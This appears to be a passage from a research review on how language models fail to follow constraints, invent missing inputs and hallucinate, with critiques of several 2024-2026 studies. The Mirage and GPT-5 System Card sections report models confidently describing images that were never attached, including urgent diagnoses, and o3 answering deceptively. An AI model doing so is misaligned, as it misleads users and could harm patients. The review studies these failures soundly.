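*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on short writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter. Fixed programs, not a language model, checked every constraint. With one constraint, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. With eight, they met any given constraint 41% of the time, but all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best model, met every constraint in more than half of the tasks with six constraints, but in less than half of those with seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

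Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, which explains the steep drop. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, it will meet eight independent ones together only 43% of the time. The same calculation with the 41% average gives much less than 5.7%, presumably because that average pools strong and weak models. Vasileva's results are far better evidence than FaithQA's that models meet every constraint less often as the number of constraints grows.

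The arrangement of constraints also affects how well models follow them. *LIFT* (2026) tested documents in which each constraint applied to one section. When the number per section stayed the same, adding constraints elsewhere in the document had only a mild effect on the strongest models, but smaller ones kept getting worse. Long conversations seem harder. In *ComplexIF* (2026), which spreads constraints over several turns, models met only 37.5% of individual constraints on average, even though leading models score near the maximum on IFEval, an older test of single-turn instructions. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports a comparison of five models in which almost every reply to a prompt with 80 rules broke at least one.

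Two of Vasileva's results also suggest that models often take in a constraint but fail to carry it out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fully satisfied 49% of constraints, but its average was 76% when near misses, such as 48 words instead of 50, earned partial credit. Asking models to plan before writing made no difference to how many constraints they could handle. When a model takes in a constraint but fails to carry it out, it is misleading to say that the constraint was absent from Ĉ(q).

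The newer tests of missing input mostly involve images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images they had not attached, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions like those evaluators commonly use, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. When they repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from nonexistent medical images, it reported disease much more often than a normal result, and its diagnoses included melanoma and heart attacks that need immediate treatment. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found that between 57.3% and 75.0% of answers lacked relevant visual evidence.

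Rates can be much lower, however. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the company removed every image from a set of questions about charts. Its earlier model o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had trained the newer model on tasks with missing content and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The 9% isn't directly comparable with the 60% in *Mirage* because the questions and scoring differ.

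### Whether to call it hallucination

The unified definition of Liu and colleagues counts only false claims as hallucinations. For software agents, they separate false beliefs from two errors an agent can make when its beliefs are correct. In a planning error it picks the wrong action, and in an instruction-following error it ignores the goal. They give the example of a user who tells an agent to click "Submit" on a payment form that has only two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". An agent that tries to click a "Submit" button is hallucinating. If the agent instead read both buttons correctly and clicked "Cancel", it would fail the user but would not be hallucinating, because its beliefs about the page would be correct.

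By this standard, most omissions are not hallucinations. Magellan was in fact born in Portugal and sailed for Spain, and a poem with eight words in each line expresses no false belief. If such failures count as hallucinations, the term soon covers every reply that a user finds unsatisfactory. Vasileva instead treats missed constraints purely as a problem of instruction following, and *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) lists forgotten instructions and misread intent as kinds of conversation failure, alongside refusals and technical faults. The distinction is also useful in practice, because a model with a false belief needs better information, whereas a model that ignored a clear instruction already had the information it needed.

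The best argument for the wider use is that replies also contain claims about the request. "Here is a summary of your article" is false if the user sent no article. This can be a hallucination even under the unified definition, because its reference world includes the conversation history, which contains no article. "Here are three explorers from Spain" is false in much the same way if the list includes Magellan without saying he was from Portugal. As with any other hallucination, the user gets a confident reply with no sign that part of it is wrong.

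It is more sensible to count only false claims that a reply states or plainly implies. If every reply also implicitly claimed to be what the user asked for, every failed instruction would be a false claim, including the poem with the wrong number of words. Under the narrower rule, the summary of the missing article is a hallucination, and so is presenting Magellan as Spanish. If the list says he was Portuguese, the reply makes no false claim and only fails to follow the instruction. The poem is also just a failure to follow the instruction, unless the reply says that each line has seven words. Hao and colleagues would count all of these as intent hallucinations, so they will report higher rates than an evaluator who follows the narrower rule.

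Model developers and researchers classify the missing-input case differently. Asadi and colleagues call it a mirage when a model invents the input itself, and use "hallucination" for false details added to a real input. A mirage can also lead to a correct answer. On six benchmarks, the models they tested kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when they received no images. OpenAI classes invented answers about missing images as deception, while the hallucination rates in the same document count factual errors. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses the term "input hallucinations", which also covers false claims about which tools the model has. A customer who compares the two companies' hallucination figures therefore has to check whether the figures include missing-input cases.

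### Ignored requests and incomplete requests

FaithQA's two kinds of error differ in whether the user gave the model what it needed. The user who asked for explorers from Spain had done so, and a clarifying question would only make them repeat themselves. The user who forgot to attach the article had not, so no model could have produced the right summary. An evaluator can tell the cases apart by asking whether a careful person who saw only the prompt could have done the task. If so, the model ignored part of the prompt; otherwise, it should have said what was missing.

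Answering "Apache" to the question about Geronimo's tribe with his name removed also fails this test, although no document is missing. The model has added a constraint of its own, which makes Ĉ(q) different from C(q). Ordinary assumptions have the same effect. Someone who asks for a pancake recipe rarely says how many people are eating, and few would call it a hallucination if the model assumed four. The definition by Hao and colleagues has no exception for harmless assumptions, so an evaluator has to add one. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra offers a workable rule. It says the model uses context to fill routine gaps and asks the user when the answer could change the outcome. This is a company's description of its own product, but the distinction is a good one, because the number of pancakes is easy to adjust, while assuming the wrong chief makes the whole answer wrong.

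Sometimes the user's request is complete, but the software loses part of it on the way to the model. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) examined 1,275 replies in which a flight-search agent presented tables of results. In 1,245 of them, every row came from the search results, and in another 25 the model garbled parts of real rows. The other five contained made-up flights with placeholder numbers such as "UA123". In all five, the agent had searched for flights bookable with air miles, but the table of results never reached the model. The developer had to fix this by making sure the table arrived, and asking the traveller for more detail would not have helped, even though the requests look incomplete when judged by the prompt alone.

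## Checking whether the question gave enough information

When an answer is wrong, the first thing to check is whether the question gave enough information. The previous section's test was whether a careful person who saw only the prompt could have done the task. The same test works here if we assume that person also knows every relevant fact. If they would still have to guess what the user meant, the question is underspecified, and more knowledge would not have made the answer reliable. Otherwise, the error has another cause.

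### Finding what is missing

One way to run this check is to look for two different answers that are both correct. If someone asks when the Giants last reached the playoffs, the answer depends on whether they mean the football team or the baseball team. Whatever separates the two answers is the missing detail. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, sort such gaps into four types:

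| What is missing | Example | What the user would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary part | "What's the capital?" | The country or region |
| A clear reference | When the Giants last reached the playoffs | Which Giants |
| A perspective or level of detail | When the First World War broke out | Whether this means the political or the military outbreak |
| A standard or preference | The best smartwatches of 2023 | What counts as best |

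A short question can leave out several details. The question in the paper's title doesn't specify which championship, how to measure wealth, or which year. A missing date is easy to overlook because the question seems complete without it. Someone who asks who holds most of the US government's debt probably means now, but a model's training text may describe the situation several years ago.

A question can include a name and still be ambiguous. "The Giants", for example, could mean the San Francisco baseball team or the New York football team. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) found no significant link between whether a question named a person, place or organization and the risk that GPT-4o would get it wrong.

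*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what people leave out of their questions, using two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the web and writes a long report with citations. The researchers reworded their questions until they got a satisfactory report. In 176 cases, the final version contained information missing from the first. The missing information included a limit of scope, such as a period or a population, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Three people are too few to give reliable percentages, but missing terms matter because a user who has never heard the right term can't supply it when asked.

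### The same question with and without its subject

Measuring the harm done by a missing detail requires comparing answers to the same question with and without it. Sadi and colleagues did this with 142 factual questions, from trivia to clinical medicine. They gave five models with publicly available parameters (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super) each question once in full and once without the main person or thing it was about, as in the Geronimo example. The accepted answer stayed the same. This produced 710 replies to the full questions and 710 to the incomplete ones.

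| Outcome | Full question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Selective risk (wrong answers as a share of attempted ones) | 39.1% | 52.0% |

All five models asked at similar rates, between 31.7% and 35.9% of the time. They differed more in how well they guessed. Selective risk rose from 41.7% to 60.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 40.7% to 43.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

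Selective risk rose while the share of prompts with a wrong answer fell slightly, and the published counts explain why. In 469 cases, a model answered both versions of a question. Removing the subject turned 97 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, a net increase of 77 errors. In another 229 cases, the model answered the full question but not the shortened one. The totals imply that about 106 of those answers to the full question were wrong and about 123 were right. The models therefore avoided about 106 errors by not answering the shortened questions, which more than offset the 77 added by guessing.

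They also lost about 123 correct answers. A real user could have replied with the missing name and might still have got the right answer, but the experiment ended after the model's first reply. Some of the drop in correct answers, from 59.9% to 31.8%, is therefore only a delay and the rest is a real loss, but the study can't show how much a second turn would recover.

The wording of the answers gave users little warning. Across full and shortened questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Models hedged 27.3% of wrong answers to shortened questions and 22.3% of those to full ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to shortened questions (5.7%) named the subject the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. Sadi and colleagues say this pattern fits the view that accuracy tests reward guessing, but they did not test that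 explanation by varying the scoring.

### How far to trust these figures

The answer key is fixed, so "wrong" here means only that an answer didn't match the intended one. A reply that Sitting Bull was a Lakota chief would be true and a reasonable reading of "this chief", but it would be marked wrong because the key lists only Geronimo's tribe. The 52.0% of attempted answers marked wrong may therefore include some with no factual error. The key can also be too lenient, because a lucky guess gets full credit. Some shortened questions still pointed strongly to one answer, so the average combines serious gaps with fairly harmless ones.

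The models were told to answer "accurately and concisely", which probably discouraged caveats, and they ran with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting. With more room to write, they might have asked for clarification more often or stated their assumptions. The 5.7% figure is especially uncertain because it comes from an automatic search for certain phrases, which can miss unusual wording.

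The labels also changed after the scoring. The two raters had at first counted most requests for clarification as wrong answers. They agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both scored for correctness, but this did not reveal the mistake because both were making it. An AI-assisted check later moved 247 replies to the abstention category, 238 of them replies to shortened questions. The correction follows the study's own rules, and the published data include the original labels so that others can check it. But all but one of the replies behind the 33.7% come from this correction. If those 238 replies had remained errors, selective risk on the shortened questions would have been about two-thirds instead of 52.0%.

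A smaller problem is that 14 of the questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw, so even the full versions were unanswerable. With those questions excluded, removing the subject raises selective risk from 34.1% to 48.8%, slightly more than in the full set. The main result still holds, and it is good evidence that removing the subject causes errors. The rates come from five models under one set of instructions, so there is no reason to expect the same numbers from a commercial chatbot.

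### Missing details in long research tasks

A long report can be partly useful, unlike a short answer that either matches the answer key or doesn't. Wen and colleagues removed details from questions in three collections of research tasks and gave both versions to three deep research agents. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each report on how well it covered what the complete question required. In the ResearchQA collection, removing scope, technical terms and preferences together cut DR Tulu's score from 0.79 to 0.29. The score of GPT-5.4 with the same search tools fell from 0.61 to 0.22.

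In one example, a question about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy was edited so that it no longer mentioned the operation. DR Tulu then wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A report on the wrong kind of bleeding is bound to lose marks, even if it is a good answer to the question the agent received. The drop is useful for measuring how much the omission hurt the user, but it doesn't show that the agent did poor research.

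The share of cited documents that supported their claims hardly changed, going from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. Neither change was statistically significant. Wen and colleagues conclude that underspecification does not lead to more hallucination. This holds only if hallucination means a faithfulness error, since the report on lung bleeding would count as an intent hallucination under the definition in the previous section. The result is also only modestly reassuring, because about half of DR Tulu's citations failed to support their claims even when the question was complete.

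The agents seldom asked for clarification. When all three kinds of detail were missing, GPT-5.4 did so in 13% to 18% of its runs, depending on the collection, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer. The agents stated their assumptions more often than the models in the short-answer study did. DR Tulu stated them in 51% of its runs on the most incomplete questions in one collection, DeepResearch Bench. How often a model discloses a guess evidently depends a lot on the task and the instructions.

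In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that did not. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large. Large gaps do more damage whether or not the agent mentions them, so this result does not show that stating assumptions makes reports worse.

### How common incomplete questions are

Both experiments created the gaps on purpose, so they can't show how often gaps occur. Huang and colleagues estimated this for four well-known question sets by having a small model, Qwen3-4B, label 3,824 questions as complete or underspecified. It flagged 15.9% of the questions in TriviaQA as underspecified and 53.4% in FRAMES, whose questions take several steps to answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored lower on the flagged questions in every set.

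The classifier is too inaccurate for these shares to be precise. It agreed with existing labels on 71% of one set of test questions and with an expert's labels on 77% of another. If it wrongly flagged 10% of complete questions, those errors alone could account for more than half of the TriviaQA figure. It also seems to flag some questions that are difficult rather than vague. One flagged FRAMES question asks who was king of Siam during the sixth-deadliest single-day terrorist attack in US history. Sources may disagree about the ranking, but a well-informed person could probably look up the attack and then the king. The question is hard mainly because it takes two steps, so a lower score on questions like this is weak evidence about the effect of missing information.

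Watson and colleagues looked for the same link on a much larger scale, with 369,837 questions. These came from 13 existing test datasets, though the paper calls them real-world queries. GPT-4o labeled each question for 17 features of wording. One was lack of specificity, which meant that the question was missing a time, place or entity, had several plausible readings, or involved a task without clear limits. GPT-4o flagged about 18% of the questions as lacking specificity.

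The researchers then had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each question. A question was safe if all six answers passed, borderline if one to three failed, and risky if four or more failed. Lack of specificity had an odds ratio of 2.38, the largest of any feature associated with higher risk. If 20% of specific questions were risky (odds of 1 to 4), this ratio would mean that about 37% of vague ones were risky.

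This result can't show that vagueness caused the errors, because vague and specific questions differ in other ways too. Most importantly, 44.5% of the questions that GPT-4o answered without a passage or a list of options were risky, against 8.0% of those that came with a passage. Many questions in such datasets were written about a particular passage and make little sense without it. The 2.38 figure is not adjusted for the dataset or the type of task. Watson and colleagues found that the direction of the effect held when they left out each dataset in turn, and they describe their results as associations. GPT-4o also both labeled the questions and answered them. If it tends to label a question vague when its subject is obscure, some of the errors on vague questions may come from missing knowledge.

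### Whether rewritten questions contain hints

Conversely, researchers have completed vague questions to see whether the answers improve. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the flagged questions, and each model then answered the questions the other had rewritten. GPT-4o's score on a set of Google searches, measured by word overlap with the accepted answer, rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. Both models improved on three of the four question sets. On the fourth, TriviaQA, GPT-4o improved but Gemini fell from 76.0% to 74.4%.

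However, the models that rewrote the questions had seen the accepted answers, so the gains are an upper bound, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They also checked whether the answers had ended up in the questions and found very little word overlap. This rules out direct copying, but a hint can give help without sharing any words with the answer. The rewritten question about Siam names the attack, the Bath School bombing of 1927, so the model no longer has to identify it, which was the hardest step. Another question asked who developed a vaccine against the disease that killed a certain composer's father, and the rewritten version specifies typhoid.

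Some rewrites changed the question to fit a doubtful answer. One question asks for the richest club in the championship, and the accepted answer is Manchester City. The Championship is the second division of English football, and Manchester City has never played in a division of that name. GPT-4o originally answered Leicester City, which has. The rewritten question asks about the Premier League instead, which makes the accepted answer reasonable. The score improves mainly because the rewrite repaired a faulty test question.

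Majurski and Matuszek (2026), in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, report a larger gain on a chemistry and biology subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. The accuracy of gpt-5-mini rose from 13.9% to 37.2% after a small model, gpt-oss-20b, rewrote the questions. The rewriting model worked from background text from which another model had removed the answer. But its instructions contained the correct answer, along with an order not to reveal it. A judge model then discarded any rewritten question that revealed more of the answer than the original did.

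Their own example suggests that hints of the answer got into the rewritten questions. The original question, from another dataset, asks what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals. The rewritten version asks which part of the electromagnetic spectrum such lasers operate in. This is much narrower, and the background text shown with it does not mention the spectrum, so the rewriting model probably took the idea from the answer.

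Two further results make it doubtful that clearer wording explains the gain. On the exam questions, models did not consistently do better with the rewritten versions than with the original questions preceded by the background text, so the extra information could help as much without any rewriting. And when the answering model had to rewrite the question itself before answering, the improvement disappeared. Majurski and Matuszek conclude that rewriting and answering work better as separate steps. But the answering model presumably did not see the correct answer when it rewrote the question, so losing hints from that answer would explain the result equally well. To separate the two explanations, they would have to repeat the experiment with a separate rewriting model that never sees the answer.

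### Testing a single wrong answer

Someone investigating a real error can avoid this problem by adding only what the user had in mind. For the question about the chief, that means adding the name Geronimo and nothing about the Apache. Ideally, the person who adds the detail doesn't know the right answer. The investigator then puts both versions of the question to the model several times, since its answers may vary by chance. If the original keeps getting wrong answers and the completed version reliably gets right ones, the missing detail was the cause.

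If the model also gets the completed question wrong, the missing information was not the only problem. This happened often in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues. Of the 245 wrong answers to shortened questions, 97 came from models that had answered the full version correctly. In nearly all the other cases, about 147, the same model had also answered the full question wrong, so asking the user for the missing detail would not have been enough to fix the answer.

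## Checking whether the model has the knowledge

If a model still gets a complete question wrong, researchers check whether it has the fact. A model that lacks the fact needs a document or further training, but one that has it may need only a different prompt. Researchers test this by asking the question in several ways and seeing whether the right answer ever appears.

### Counting only confident errors

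Kim and colleagues use this check to sort errors, and they also define hallucination more narrowly, as a wrong answer that doesn't explicitly express uncertainty. They argue that current models write fluently about nearly everything, so requiring an error to sound plausible would exclude almost no errors. A phrase like "I'm not sure" matters because it gives the reader a reason to check.

In their experiments, a reply counted as uncertain if the model declined to answer or gave a confidence score of zero. An answer with a confidence score of 10% would count as confident, which fits poorly with their definition. They report that the scores added little, because models gave high scores even to wrong answers and nearly always gave scores close to zero when declining to answer.

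Kim and colleagues read 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, to see how they defined the word. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, and the rest used it for text that is unfaithful to a source or contradicts itself. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) likewise objects that most evaluations check only whether an answer is correct, so a confident error counts the same as one the model flagged as doubtful.

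Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously.

About 14 of the 91 papers took uncertainty into account, either as something distinct from hallucination or as a sign of it, and concluded that models needed outside knowledge or retraining. Roughly 10 of those 14 had not done the easy check of whether the errors persisted when the wording changed. The 10 include papers for which the check made no sense, so the figure somewhat overstates the neglect.

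### The rewording test

Take the question "The Java Trench is part of which ocean?", to which the answer is the Indian Ocean. Kim and colleagues recommend roughly this procedure:

1. Write about ten other wordings that mean the same and add no hints. "Which ocean contains the Java Trench?" is fine, but "Which ocean between Africa and Australia contains the Java Trench?" gives the answer away.
2. Combine each wording with several instructions, such as "Return a concise answer only. No explanation."
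3. Have the model answer each combination, with little or no randomness in how it picks tokens.
4. Compare all the replies with the correct answer and label the question.

The label depends on the reply to the original question and on whether certain replies appear anywhere else:

| Reply to the original question | Replies to the other versions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Indian Ocean" | Anything | No hallucination |
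| "Pacific Ocean" | "Indian Ocean" at least once | Semantic illusion |
| "Pacific Ocean" | Never "Indian Ocean", but "I don't know" at least once | Expressed uncertainty |
| "Pacific Ocean" | Only wrong oceans, with no sign of doubt | Confabulation |

"Semantic illusion" and "confabulation", two names for hallucinations, both come from the study of people. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. Confabulation is a clinical term for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive.

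The full experiment used 30 wordings, three instructions and five sampling settings, or 450 replies per question. Ten wordings gave nearly the same labels as 30, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of about 0.8. A developer can therefore get a usable label from about 30 replies, using ten wordings under three instructions. Further attempts can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on the share of errors where the model cannot produce the fact.

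Because the rule labels the question as a whole, it can contradict the definition of hallucination as a confident error. Suppose the model answers "I don't know" to the original question and "Indian Ocean" to one of the other questions. The rule classifies this as a semantic illusion, and hence a hallucination, even though the model honestly told the user it didn't know. In the third row of the table, the model confidently gave the user a false answer, but the rule doesn't count this as a hallucination because the model expressed doubt elsewhere.

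### Lucky guesses

The semantic illusion label requires only one right answer, so a model could get it by luck. Suppose a model knows nothing about the Java Trench and picks one of the five oceans at random. In ten independent attempts, it would name the Indian Ocean at least once 89% of the time. A model that guessed a stranger's birthday ten times would get the right date at least once 2.7% of the time. The two models are equally ignorant, but the first would usually count as having the knowledge because its question has fewer plausible answers.

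Luck plays a smaller part than these figures suggest, because a model tends to repeat itself, so its replies are not independent. But luck could still explain some of the correct answers in the published results. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma 3 12B answered only 17% of the wordings correctly and Llama 3.1 8B only 13%, roughly what guessing among six or eight options would achieve.

Kim and colleagues checked whether their rewordings had leaked hints. They compared the probability of the right answer after the original question with its probability after a reworded one, and found almost no difference on average for either semantic illusions or confabulations. This makes widespread leaks unlikely. It is weaker evidence about the few wordings that worked, because an average over 30 wordings can hide leaks in a few of them. It also doesn't test whether the model got those answers right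 by luck.

A stricter threshold would solve most of the problem. If more than half of the ten answers had to be right, the model that picks oceans at random would pass less than 1% of the time. But most of the semantic illusions in the study would also fail, and some of them presumably reflect facts that the model has but only occasionally produces. Investigators should therefore record how often the right answer appeared and how many plausible answers there were, because the label doesn't show either.

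### Inviting the model to say "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues labeled the wrong answers twice. The first time, they used three instructions that all required the model to answer. The second time, they added a fourth instruction, to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

| Share of wrongly answered questions | Answer-only instructions | With "I don't know" invited as well |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.36 | 0.04 |
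| Semantic illusion | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.32 |

One sentence reduced the number of questions classed as confabulations by nearly nine-tenths, but a question leaves that category if the model gives an uncertain reply to any one of its wordings. The model may have said "I don't know" to every version or to only one. The table therefore doesn't show how often the model would abstain if a user asked the original question.

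The replies to the original questions did not change either. In the first round, a question counted as a confabulation only if none of the replies, including the reply to the original, expressed doubt. About 0.30 of the 0.32 in the bottom row must have come from these confabulations, so nearly all of these users would still have received a confident error.

The table also leaves out every question that the model originally answered correctly, and the model may abstain on some of those when invited to. A developer would have to add the invitation to the real prompt and measure coverage and selective risk together to find out how many correct answers are lost.

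### Which errors existing methods correct

If the labels are useful, they should predict which remedies work. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using factual questions from two collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models had to answer from memory.

Methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they had flagged, but only 3.9% of the flagged confabulations. These results are for answer-only instructions, and inviting "I don't know" hardly changed them. The methods corrected a smaller share of all errors, because their detectors missed about a third of each kind. Methods classed as adding outside knowledge did better on confabulations, correcting about 20%.

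An obvious objection is that the gap follows from the definition. A confabulation is defined as an error that no change of prompt corrects, so methods that add no information would be expected to fail on it. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question, not the other wordings or the labels. They add that the gap also appears for methods that don't paraphrase, such as those that change how the model picks its tokens or read its internal activity.

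The reply shows that the methods weren't simply repeating the labeling test, but a selection problem remains. A question is labeled a confabulation because the model has failed it many times in a row, so a method that gets one more answer from the same model will probably fail too. Semantic illusions are easier for the methods, because the model already answers the median one correctly in 13% or 17% of wordings. Just rewording the question would often fix it. The methods look much less impressive when the 29.5% is compared with that baseline.

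The definition doesn't settle what happens when a method supplies new facts, so the figure of about 20% is more informative. But it averages only three methods. One of them, the Constraint Score from *Beyond Facts*, checks a reply against the user's request without looking anything up. Another has a larger model supply evidence to a smaller one. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well a good search would do when it finds the right page.

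Kim and colleagues also conclude that detectors mostly pick up expressed uncertainty, which they count as a failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, uncertainty-based detectors gave those questions an average hallucination score of 0.57 when the labeling included "I don't know", compared with 0.42 for both kinds of hallucination. But the detectors were run only on the original question, which the model had nearly always answered confidently and wrongly, so flagging those answers was correct by the paper's own definition. The criticism is fairer with answer-only instructions, but the category then makes up only 2% of the errors.

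### Stricter tests of what a model knows

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, used a much stricter test of knowledge. They asked three small models each question six times with a neutral prompt. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were, and set aside the cases in between. They then changed the prompt to see whether the models would get known facts wrong.

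The mildest change was an instruction to be factual and precise. In the Java Trench question, which comes from this experiment, Mistral 7B placed the trench in the Indian Ocean with the neutral prompt and in the Pacific with this instruction. The harshest change put three other questions with wrong answers before the real question. The models got between 4% and 24% of known facts wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the change.

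Simhi and colleagues next tried to correct the errors by adding a sentence that asked for factual, precise answers regardless of problems in the text. It corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts and 0.8% to 3.2% of those on unknown ones. The difference supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, though the sentence is nearly the same as the instruction that had caused some of the errors. When a model usually gets a question right, almost any change to a prompt that caused an error may restore the right answer. Other wordings of the sentence also worked about as well, so it probably didn't work by making the models more careful.

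A follow-up, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for firmer evidence that the known facts were in the parameters. It used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it is answering. The researchers averaged the activity behind correct answers and behind hallucinations, took the difference, and added a multiple of it while the model worked:

new activity = old activity + α × (average for correct answers − average for hallucinations)

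The number α sets the strength of the push. Steering adds no information about trenches or oceans, so when it produces the right answer, the fact was probably already in the model. On TriviaQA, it corrected about 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. Either a model can fail six times on a fact it has, or some of the corrections on unknown facts were lucky. Steering makes little sense as a remedy for errors on known facts, because the original neutral prompt had produced the right answer six times out of six.

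The share of errors that seem to involve knowledge depends heavily on the test. *HACK* reports that Llama 3.1 8B knew 66% of the TriviaQA facts and did not know 31%. When told to be accurate, it got about 5% of the known ones wrong, or 3.5% of all the questions. If it also got all the unknown ones wrong, only about one error in ten occurred despite knowledge. In the study by Kim and colleagues, which included the same model, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions.

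The question sets differ, but the results probably differ mainly because the tests use different thresholds for counting an answer as known. One test requires six right answers out of six, while the other accepts a single right answer among dozens. A claim that most hallucinations are failures to use existing knowledge therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

### Confident wording and internal certainty

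*HACK* also sorts errors by how certain the model was, which gives four types:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the fact** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **The model doesn't know it** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Certainty here is measured by the model's probabilities, regardless of how the answer is worded. One measure is the probability of the answer's first token, and another is the gap between that probability and the runner-up's. The model that states a stranger's birthday while giving every date the same probability is very uncertain in this sense, but Kim and colleagues would call its reply confident. A company that claims to have removed "confident hallucinations" could be using either sense of the word.

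Certainty misalignment is the most troublesome type, because a system that abstains when the probability is low lets these errors through. *HACK* found that they accounted for 9% to 43% of errors on known facts, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. The percentages also depend on the cutoff for certainty, which the researchers chose to best separate right answers from wrong ones. Methods that abstain when certainty is low did well on hallucinations in general but much worse on this type. A classifier that uses the model's internal activity did better on these errors, particularly when its training data included extra examples of them.

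### Answers that vary from one attempt to the next

"Confabulation" already had another technical meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. In their example, a model sometimes correctly gives the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly gives it as KRAS G12D. Kim and colleagues would call the wrong answer a semantic illusion, because the model also gives the right one.

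The definitions overlap only in part. If a user asks about the Java Trench several times, they compare as follows (assuming that no other wording produces a right answer or an "I don't know"):

| Replies | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific, Atlantic, Arctic | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Pacific, Indian, Pacific | The wrong answers are confabulations | Semantic illusion, if the original reply was wrong |
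| Pacific, Pacific, Pacific | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

Some papers still use the older meaning, including *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, so a reader can't tell from the word alone which errors a method targets.

Farquhar and colleagues detect arbitrary answers with a measure called semantic entropy. They have the model answer a question ten times and use a second model to group answers that mean the same, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In the simpler version of the method, the probability P(c) of each meaning c is its share of the ten answers, and the semantic entropy is:

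SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

If all ten answers put the trench in the Pacific, the result is 0. If six give the Pacific and four the Indian Ocean, it is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. If two answers give each of the five oceans, it is about 1.61.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.79 at separating right from wrong answers, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. Chance would give 50%. Ordinary entropy, which treats differently worded answers as different, scored 0.69. Unlike the rewording test, semantic entropy doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, so a developer can use it while a system is running. But a model that always answers "Pacific" has an entropy of zero and looks reliable even if the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their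 method does not cover such consistent errors.

They also attribute varying answers to a lack of knowledge, whereas Kim and colleagues take one right answer among them as a sign that the model has access to the fact. Each interpretation can be right for different questions. A model that sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D has clearly learned something about the drug, even though the last letter varies, so neither "known" nor "unknown" describes this case very well.

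### Larger models and facts that rewording can't reach

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B are small, and larger models store more facts. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including Gemma 3 12B, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage containing the fact, cut off just before the answer, and had the model continue the text or answer a question about it. The model had eight attempts, and they counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable answers to either task were right.

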